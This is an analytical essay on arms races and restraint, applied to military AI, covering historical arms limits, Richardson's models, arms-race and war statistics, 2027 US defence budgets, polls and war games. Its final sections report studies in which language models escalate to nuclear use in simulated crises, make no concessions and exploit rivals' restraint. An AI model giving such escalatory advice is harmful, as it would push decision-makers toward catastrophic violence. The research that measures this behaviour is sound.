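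According to CNAS, such complicated rules worked when the rules for submarines and bombers did not because only two states had to agree. The treaties also limited what those states built in peacetime, so neither government had to hold back in the middle of a battle.

### Races against a rival that was behind or absent

In two important cases, learning that a rival was far behind did not restore restraint, as it should have if fear of the rival had destroyed it.

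American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left its laboratory at Los Alamos soon afterwards because the original reason for the work had gone, but almost none of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August.

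Some rivalry remained in 1945, since the war with Japan continued and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. But the Manhattan Project's size also kept it going. It had cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people, and its leaders wanted a result to show for it. In Armstrong's model, a long lead allows whoever is ahead to be careful, but American leaders in 1945 treated theirs as an opportunity to finish and use the weapon.

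The "missile gap" began after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The figures for Soviet intercontinental missiles changed as follows:

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

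The early estimates were mainly about what Soviet factories could produce, and Soviet leaders encouraged them by boasting. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was far ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The air force had wanted more, and Kennedy's government would have found a much smaller number hard to defend in Congress. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead helped to produce an arms race in which the Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970.

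These cases weaken the claim that rivalry alone erodes restraint. A foreign threat, real or imagined, can lead a state to start a programme, which then continues because budgets, careers and elections at home depend on it. The cases also suggest that better intelligence would help less than the models imply, because the people who benefit from the programme still have a reason to support it after an error about the rival is corrected.

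### Restraint that the rival did not return

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and possession of these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin finally acknowledged the illegal programme in 1992.

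American restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to hold back. Some former Soviet officials said their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty provided no inspections that could disprove this. Even so, the United States did not restart its own programme when it suspected a violation. Its nuclear deterrent meant that it did not need Soviet compliance to be safe.

Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains that the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system because powerful states thought biological weapons less effective than others they had, so they saw less need for monitoring. The later treaty on chemical weapons does include inspections, since armies thought gas more useful in battle. Trager believes that the ban on biological weapons probably reduced their influence despite the huge Soviet violation,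 because governments could not openly possess them and scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be certain what states would have built without the ban.

### Conditions for lasting restraint

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of an arms limit depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. States want a limit more when the weapon has little military value and when it horrifies them because it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely. Military value matters most. States have kept nuclear weapons, though they are more terrible than gas, because no other weapon does what they do.

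A limit is easier to maintain if the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is clear, if each state can see whether the others are complying, and if few states have to agree. Armed forces must also be able to obey it in combat, and the submarine rules failed this test. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter little. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, but the superpowers showed restraint over anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement.

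Many of these arrangements last because states fear a reply in kind. The political scientist James Morrow, cited by Lamberth and Scharre, studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped states to coordinate, and democracies were somewhat slower to abandon them after an enemy's breach, but Morrow judged that "unilateral restraint is rare". The American renunciation of biological weapons, which had low military value, is an exception.

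Applied to three uses of AI, the conditions suggest the following:

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High | Doubtful for launch decisions, higher for warning | Potentially very high |
| Horror | Strong among campaigners, disputed by armed forces | Strong, from fear of accidental war | Uneven, since the worst dangers are hypothetical |
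| Clear line | Difficult | Clear for launch orders, vague for advice | No natural threshold |
| Verification | Poor for software, better for hardware | Very poor | Possible for large data centres, harder for their use |
| States needed | Many | Nine nuclear powers, and three above all | Two at first, more as models spread |

Autonomous weapons meet few of the conditions for restraint. Trager thinks they would be harder to ban than chemical or biological weapons because they may allow precise attacks without exposing soldiers, and he doubts that some states would accept the intrusive monitoring a ban needs. He suggests letting a few states keep the most advanced systems in return for stopping their spread, as the nuclear powers do. CNAS proposes limiting things that outsiders can observe. For example, states that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones,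 whatever their software. Inspectors could check that more easily, but armies would have to give up cheap, manually controlled weapons they already depend on. States could also agree on how armed robot ships should behave near other vessels. Like the limits on bombing, such a rule could be broken by accident. A faulty sensor could cause a violation, and the other side might mistake it for an attack.

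Restraint has better prospects for AI in nuclear command, because few governments see much to gain from letting software order a launch and only nine states would have to agree. But states could not observe whether a rival had kept its promise. The gas ban also lacked inspections, but every army would have noticed a gas attack, whereas a government might never learn that a rival had automated part of its command system. Such a promise will therefore last mainly if each state distrusts its own software enough to keep it anyway. That would still be restraint, though an agreement would add only a little to it. The recent American and Chinese statements on human control mainly concern this use of AI.

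Frontier models are easiest to limit during training, which needs large numbers of specialised chips. This makes them similar to battleships, which rivals could count in the shipyard. But once a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it on far less hardware. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of GPT-3, an early language model, appeared within 14 months, and that a model from Meta leaked soon after the company tried to restrict access.

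Better methods also weaken any limit on computing power. The computation needed to recognise images at a given level of performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If the same rate held for frontier models, after three years a developer could stay below a fixed limit and still build a model that would have needed 16 times as much computation at the start. States would have to lower the limit repeatedly and renegotiate it each time. American controls on chip exports, which began in October 2022, hold a rival back but leave the United States free to continue. They are a way of competing rather than a form of mutual restraint, and they do not solve this problem.

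### Whether these are the right cases

Scharre and Lamberth drew their conditions from the same cases the conditions are meant to explain, which makes the fit look better than it is. Gas now seems a weapon of limited value partly because armies managed without it. Few people would have predicted that in September 1939, when the British government had already issued about 38 million gas masks. A proper test of the theory would rate a weapon's value, horror and visibility before anyone knew what states did with it, but nobody can yet rate most military uses of AI with any confidence.

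The historical record is also selective. It preserves treaties that governments signed and promises they conspicuously broke, but contains much less about weapons that ministers quietly rejected or dangerous practices that no one thought to limit. Including more of the rejected weapons would make states look more restrained, while including more of the overlooked practices would make them look less so. The famous successes are also not independent cases. Ancient taboos on poison helped make the modern gas ban possible, and AI has no comparable tradition.

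Dumbacher (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion in *The Path of Most Resistance* by using different comparisons. She argues that advanced AI will be an information technology and that comparing it with nuclear weapons is misleading, so she compares it with computer networks, the use of radio frequencies and automation. States have coordinated on some of these through technical standards and voluntary norms, but have not accepted binding limits like those on missiles or chemical weapons. They have reached no agreements on automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. People do not see such technologies at work, and the harms are spread out, so leaders feel little urgency.

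Dumbacher's comparison fits cyberattacks and intelligence analysis well but armed drones less well, and she lists autonomy in weapons with aircraft and chemical compounds among the technologies with direct physical effects. AI belongs in both groups because it has many uses. As CNAS observes, a pledge to keep AI out of war would resemble nineteenth-century states promising not to use industrial technology. Those states did write rules for particular industrial products, such as expanding bullets and submarines, and some of the rules worked. Analogies are therefore more useful for particular uses of AI than for AI as a whole, and different uses may need different analogies.

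Even the best-chosen cases concern how many weapons states built, whom they attacked and which treaties they kept. They contain little evidence about whether rivals tested their weapons less thoroughly to save time, though thorough testing is the form of restraint that most race models describe.

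## Statistics on arms races and war, and spending on military AI

A few famous arms races can support almost any conclusion, so some researchers have looked for patterns across many races. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began this work while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He wanted to use equations to describe how fear makes rivals arm.

### Richardson's equations

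Let x be the armaments of State A and y those of State B. Richardson's model gives the speed at which each changes:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

A arms faster when B has more weapons, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The cost of A's own weapons slows its arming, and α measures how strongly. The last term, g, is A's grievance, which makes it arm even if B has no weapons. For B, the same three quantities are l, β and h.

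If both states have grievances, the race settles at a steady level when αβ is greater than kl, meaning that the states' sensitivity to cost outweighs their sensitivity to each other's arms. When αβ is less than kl, both sides arm ever faster.

Suppose that both states have a grievance of 4 and a cost rate of 0.5, so αβ is 0.25. If each reacts to the other at a rate of 0.3, kl is only 0.09 and the race settles at 20 units of arms each. At that level, fear adds 6 units a year, grievance adds 4 and cost removes 10. If each state reacts twice as strongly, kl rises to 0.36 and the race no longer settles. Each state then adds a net 6 units a year when both have 20, and 8 when both have 40.

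A weak reaction from one state can be enough to stop a runaway race. If A reacts at 0.9 but B at only 0.2, the product kl is 0.18 and the race settles, with A at 80 units and B at 40. Grievances change the level at which a race settles, but not whether it can settle. Richardson suspected that much of what states condemn as aggression in a rival is only defensiveness, according to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

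He tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914. Their total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. The increases rose almost exactly in line with the total, as the model predicts for a runaway race.

The fit is close, but it rests on only four data points, and other causes could have produced the same curve. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that spending can also accelerate because of domestic pressures, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both countries fear a third. He finds little evidence that any pair of states has followed stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan came closest, between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.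 Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson believed that runaway arms races could end in war, though he noted that historians mention an arms race in only 10 of the 84 wars from 1820 to 1929. The modern debate began with Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates. The result was meant to be high only if both sides had armed quickly at the same time. The table gives his figures and those of two later studies.

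| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's result was so stark partly because he split each world war into many pairs of enemies and counted every pair as a separate war, so a single arms race before 1914 could supply several of his 23 cases. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, also objected that Wallace's index could be high when only one side was arming, and he could not reproduce the index. When Diehl recoded the major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, the link between arms races and war almost vanished. With so few cases, a difference between 23 and 12 percent could easily be due to chance.

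*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tried to settle the matter by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive link, even with the disputed pairs from the world wars removed. In the version shown in the table, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars. If arms races made no difference, about 6 would have, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Even so, nearly three-quarters of these disputes did not end in war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

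All three studies start from disputes that had already broken out, so their data leave out any arms race that frightened both sides enough to prevent a dispute. This omission matters because some writers think arming keeps the peace. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, argues that wars have followed build-ups only because the state under attack was too weak.

In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) tested whether arming deters attacks. They studied pairs of states that were strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, and identified arms races without looking at whether disputes followed. Rivals had more disputes and more wars after an arms race, whereas deterrence should have led to fewer disputes.

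None of this proves that the weapons caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. The link would be spurious if hostility led states both to arm and to fight.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose 30 percent of disputes between bitter rivals and 5 percent of disputes between mild rivals become wars, whether or not they follow an arms race. Bitter rivals have 100 disputes, 40 of them after an arms race, and mild rivals have 200, 20 of them after an arms race. In total, 13 of the 60 disputes that follow an arms race become wars (22 percent), compared with 27 of the other 240 (11 percent). Arms races therefore appear to double the risk of war, even though they have no effect on it in this example.

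Gibler and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals and modelling the start of disputes separately from the start of wars. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and a government that expects a war has reason to arm for it. An arms race is therefore a reasonable warning sign of war, but it is weaker evidence that cutting arms would prevent one.

### Whether competition over AI fits the definition

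Wallace's threshold for an arms race is growth in military spending of more than 10 percent a year after inflation. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre judges that military AI falls far short of this threshold. He bases this on an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in the 2020 budget year, about 0.7 percent of its defence budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at barely 1 percent.

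He instead sees a contest over adoption, in which the United States has large advantages in chips and skilled people but a military bureaucracy that is slow to use them. Such slowness may be less of a handicap for an autocracy. An armed force can win this kind of contest without spending much, by changing its rules and habits faster than its rival.

American plans have since grown enormously. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published in April, includes these requests:

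| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share of the $1,450 billion total request |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, mainly computing | 46.0 | 3.2% |
| Other AI projects | 2.9 | 0.2% |
| Drones and autonomous systems | 53.6 | 3.7% |
| Total | 102.5 | 7.1% |

AI alone would therefore take about 3.4 percent of the budget. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also counts systems that link the services' command networks, which brings the total to $58.5 billion, or 4 percent. The steepest rise is for a new office for autonomous warfare, which began with $225 million, according to Trimble's article *Debrief* in Aviation Week. The request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much.

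These figures exaggerate the change. The department describes the drone money as an investment over several years, so comparing it with one year's budget makes it look larger than it is. Much of the money is also not for AI. It includes $14.4 billion for defence against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. The software and controls that let autonomous systems work together would get $4.5 billion.

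Congress may never approve most of this money. All the sums in the table belong to a one-off $350 billion package, separate from the regular budget, and Congress had not passed the package by late November. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported on 12 November that the full request looked unlikely to pass. A week later, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying the package was "not going to happen".

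The regular budget contains far less. The department requested only $1 billion in regular money for the autonomous warfare office, and the committees that had acted by September approved that amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The report lists no regular money for the new AI infrastructure. Senators have since proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the one-off request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists drones, munitions and missile defence among its priorities. If the rest of the package fails, AI's share will probably be much closer to Scharre's 1 percent than to 3.4 percent.

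The full request for total military spending is 44 percent above the 2026 budget, far beyond Wallace's threshold. If Congress provides only the $1.1 trillion in regular funding, the increase is about 9 percent before inflation, which is below the threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its plan the largest regular defence budget in American history after adjusting for inflation, and notes that it equals 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

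An arms race involves at least two states, so China's spending matters too. China's official defence budget has recently grown by about 7 percent a year, which is fast but below the threshold, and the published budget does not list AI separately. Researchers at Georgetown University used Chinese military contracts from 2020 to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was the same order of magnitude as American spending at the time, but it is weak evidence of what China spends in 2026. Without a newer figure, nobody can show that the two countries' military AI budgets are rising together.

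The American increase has other reasons besides China. The Department of War says its drone programme builds on lessons from recent conflicts, and Rogers wanted any extra money to fill the gap left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. The Senate committee refers to China along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. On the evidence so far, the United States has proposed spending on the scale of an arms race but has not yet paid for it, and only part of the proposal is a response to China.

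### Commercial spending and the gap between models

Commercial investment is much larger than military spending on AI. Amazon alone put more than twice as much into AI infrastructure in 2025 as the Department of War wants for its own. Scharre argues that counting private money would make the race bigger but even less of an arms race, since most of that money does not go into weapons. CEPA suggests judging the commercial contest by revenue and market share, and finds that the measures are mixed but point to an American lead. For example, the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers.

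However, civilian and military spending are becoming harder to separate. The department's infrastructure plan combines government-owned computing with facilities that contractors own and run. A data centre built for commercial customers can later serve the armed forces without appearing in any defence budget for the year it was built. Military spending figures therefore understate how much AI a state could use in a war, but using commercial figures instead would overstate how much it intends to use.

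The leading models are easier to compare than the budgets. Ferguson is a historian and Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but their 2026 forecasts of how soon others would match Mythos both imply a lead of months, not decades. That gap is narrow enough to meet Wallace's condition that the rivals be roughly comparable. In Armstrong's model, a rival this close also puts the leader under more pressure to cut safety than a distant one would.

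### What budgets reveal about restraint

Spending data can show what a government considers urgent and whether its budget rises after a rival's does. They are a poor measure of caution, because careful development also costs money. Part of the $4.5 billion for collaborative software would pay for tests, and a government that cancelled them would spend less while taking more risk. The January 2026 memo that put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment" required no new spending. An army can also buy a commercial model cheaply and let it choose targets, with little effect on the budget.

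How a government spends can be more informative than how much it spends. Defense One (2026) points out that American forces have no established doctrine for fighting with drone swarms. Buying thousands of drones before deciding how to use them would be a sign of haste, while buying a few hundred for trials would not. Legislators can also use the budget to impose restraint. A clause in the Senate's defence policy bill would withhold some of the autonomous warfare office's money, and some of the defence secretary's travel budget, until the department delivers overdue reports to Congress. The clause would not require the department to test anything, however.

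Direct measures of caution would include the number of planned tests a programme completes, the time between a system's delivery and its first use, and the number of accidents. Accidents are the easiest to count. Scharre reports that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the forces. Armed forces accept such losses as part of preparing for war, so a high number is not evidence that a rival has made them careless. A rise in accidents after a rival's advance would be better evidence, if training and the number of systems in use had stayed about the same.

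## War games, survey experiments and opinion polls

Budgets and accident counts can show that a government grew less careful after a rival's advance, but not whether it would have done so anyway. Experiments can compare how people respond with and without a rival's advance. Researchers tell one randomly chosen group that a rival is building a weapon, tell another group nothing about it, and compare their answers. Because the groups are assigned at random, a large difference between them can be attributed to the information. The weakness is that the respondents do not run a government and face no consequences if they are wrong.

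### When others have autonomous weapons

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that 55 percent opposed fully autonomous weapons. Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops (Carpenter, 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*).

Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm this opposition was by asking some respondents a plain question and first giving others a reason to want the weapons. Support rose when people read that other states had autonomous weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) concludes that opposition depends on context and that officials can shift it by presenting the weapons as necessary.

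Among those who got the plain question, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. If five in every hundred respondents had switched from opposing to supporting, the two sides would have tied, so even a modest effect could matter politically. Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the percentages may not match those of the whole country. The comparison between groups is more reliable because he assigned the versions at random.

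Carpenter objected to the design in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She wrote that Horowitz had asked people to imagine benefits but never a malfunction or a massacre of civilians, and that many had stayed opposed even so. Horowitz answered that he already knew the public disliked the weapons and wanted to see whether people would still dislike them after hearing good arguments for them. He had also told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others.

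Carpenter's objection matters less here than it would in a study of what people think without prompting, because governments that want a weapon talk to the public about foreign threats. The experiment roughly measures the effect of such talk. It shows that a rival's weapons can weaken public resistance to having the same weapons, but not that people would accept less testing or that an official with access to intelligence would react the same way.

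Brookings, a Washington research institute, surveyed 2,000 American internet users in August 2018 and found a similar pattern for AI in warfare generally, with support rising if adversaries were already developing the technology. American supporters of autonomous weapons also mention rivals unprompted, according to Good Authority, a political science site. They explained their views by talking about protecting "our troops" and about national security in a robot arms race, and few mentioned foreign civilians.

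In a newer experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues questioned people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This made no significant difference to support for autonomous weapons, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people in similar ways in all four countries. The result does not contradict Horowitz's, because his experiment varied whether others had the weapon, not who the enemy was. Together the two experiments suggest that facing a hostile state does not by itself make people less cautious about autonomous weapons, but that the fear of lacking what others have may do so.

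Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on their moral conviction and on whether they worry about the weapon itself or its results. Someone who objects to any machine deciding to kill has little reason to change their mind when a rival builds one, but a person whose objection is that the machines make mistakes might decide that falling behind would be worse.

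### What polls find

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent poll, which surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in nine countries, including Taiwan and the two main competitors, China and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country.

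The poll did not vary a rival's behaviour, but some of its patterns fit the idea that fear of others weakens restraint. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, contrary to Jungherr and colleagues' prediction, perhaps because they regarded it as a strategic necessity. Other patterns fit less well. In Britain and the United States, support was higher among people who trusted the United States, and the strongest predictor overall was a belief that AI benefits society. These correlations do not establish causation, since people who distrust Russia may differ from others in many other ways.

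Older polls show that such opinions may do little to constrain a government. In Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, support was 60 percent in India, 47 percent in China and 34 percent in the United States. Russians were the most opposed, at 69 percent, yet Russia now deploys such weapons. In December 2020 Ipsos found that 62 percent of respondents across all the countries it polled opposed the weapons and 21 percent supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, paid for that survey.

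The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. ITIF's *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026) reports an American poll about the limits AI companies place on the use of their products, taken in February 2026 during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over such limits. When the question said only that the government might want to use the technology differently, 73 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans backed the companies. When the alternative was to give the military full access "to ensure national security", support fell to 58 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans. Even then, 53 percent of all respondents sided with the companies and 29 percent with the military.

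Mentioning national security was associated with a drop of 22 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, although part of this may come from offering people a second option. Sarah Kreps found something similar in polls on drone strikes, according to Carpenter. Support was lower when pollsters stopped telling people that the strikes were legal and effective, and lower again when they mentioned civilian casualties. Similarly, a poll on AI safety rules that mentions only the dangers of AI will probably find more support for rules than one that adds that China might get ahead.

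### War games with people

In a war game, players act as leaders or commanders in a crisis and face the consequences of their decisions over several rounds. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that this makes a war game more realistic than a survey. Much of its value comes from the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they noticed, what they ignored and why they acted as they did. Militaries and institutes use war games to train officers and to explore problems with no real cases to study, such as a nuclear war or a crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

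Few games have a comparison group. To learn whether a rival's use of AI makes commanders less cautious, researchers would need many teams to play the same crisis, half against a rival that automates its forces and half against one that does not. Suppose 50 percent of teams would remove human approval against the automated rival and 30 percent against the other. Researchers would need about 90 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With five players to a team, that means 900 people, ideally with experience of government. Designing a game takes months and experts are scarce, so organisers often run one only once or twice. Such a game can reveal a danger nobody had thought of, but it cannot show how often the danger would arise or whether the rival's use of AI caused it.

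Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national-security experts and language models the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. This is evidence against treating a model as a substitute for an experienced official. The study does not show whether the experts would have been more careful against another rival.

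### Language models as players

Researchers can cheaply run the same crisis hundreds of times with language models, which solves the problem of small samples. Panda and Reddie object that the results then describe language models, not human leaders. They are right, but the models' behaviour now matters too, because armed forces are adopting them as advisers. A model that recommends escalation whenever a rival escalates could erode restraint even if people still made every decision.

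In the first widely noticed study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let language models, now long out of date, run invented nations. The models included earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and Meta's Llama-2 Chat, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Most of the models escalated, and some began arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern.

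### An arms race with two choices

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 1,535 short scenarios, each built on a simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma. In one prisoner's dilemma, the defence minister of a medium-sized state is negotiating with a rival over autonomous strike drones and must choose whether to limit or accelerate. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

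Most of the scenarios concern other subjects, but they show the same split. The table shows how often models playing against copies of themselves made the choice that was best for both sides together.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
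| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% |

A player that followed game theory would race in the prisoner's dilemma and often hold back in the trust dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, cooperating more in the prisoner's dilemma. A model's restraint in one kind of rivalry therefore does not reliably predict its restraint in another.

A model with a high score can still give a state bad advice. If one state limits its drones on the advice of Claude Opus 4.5 while its rival follows Grok 4.1 Fast, the first state gets its worst outcome. When different models played each other, scores fell by six points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

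The models were less restrained when the scenario looked more like a game. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, adding numerical payoffs reduced socially beneficial results by about 11 points on average. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, models made the selfish choice in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A planning office that reduces a crisis to a table of gains and losses before consulting a model may get more aggressive advice than one that describes the crisis in words.

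Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies. A trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. Promises were less reliable. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. Models that had been cautious often drove straight on once they were told that the other side would swerve. Crashes rose from 6 percent of games to 26 percent when the players exchanged messages, and to 38 percent when they made contracts. This is some of the most direct evidence that a rival's expected behaviour changes a model's restraint. Contrary to the usual fear, the models became less cautious when they were assured of the rival's caution. Reassurance helps in a trust dilemma, but in a game like Chicken it can encourage the other side to take more risks.

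### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, and against copies of themselves, as leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. In every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

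At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. After one side took a nuclear step, even a warning, the other backed down only 25 percent of the time.

How far the games escalated depended heavily on the opponent. In a scenario about protecting an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same scenario, the game reached nuclear use. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained and lost. Claude did not match its restraint and learned that it could escalate safely.

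Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 even more:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Median highest level of escalation (full nuclear war is 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The military balance was the same in both columns, but in the games with deadlines, waiting meant certain defeat. Advocates of racing describe falling behind in AI the same way. Payne concedes that these games also had different stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

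The game's rules also encouraged escalation. In each turn, the player that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that held back therefore lost territory unless its opponent held back at least as much. This makes the lack of concessions less surprising than it would be in a real crisis, where avoiding war spares a country's cities.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises another rule, which Payne included to imitate the confusion of war. The program occasionally replaced a model's nuclear-level choice with a more aggressive one, but never with a milder one. It did this 46 times, causing two of the three full nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war.

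According to the essay, even the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes in at most 11 percent of its actions. This is compatible with the headline figure of 95 percent of games, because an average game contained about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 percent of games would include at least one. The figure for whole games makes the models look more prone to nuclear strikes than the figure for single decisions does, though an adviser that chose a nuclear strike in one of every ten decisions would still be alarming.

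Panda and Reddie suspect that the models learned this behaviour from what strategists write. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Writers have said much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. If Panda and Reddie are right, the models reproduce the language of rivalry without the private doubts that have restrained real leaders.

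### Single decisions and unstable advice

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, got much milder results when they asked models for single recommendations. They gave eight models 151 nuclear scenarios in many versions, ran each version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended either threatening or using them 8 to 23 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline in Payne's study but almost never recommended using them when asked once in this one, so much of the difference comes from the design of the studies.

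In some versions, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This significantly raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The state the model was advising made a bigger difference. The share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the study can't measure how much is bias.

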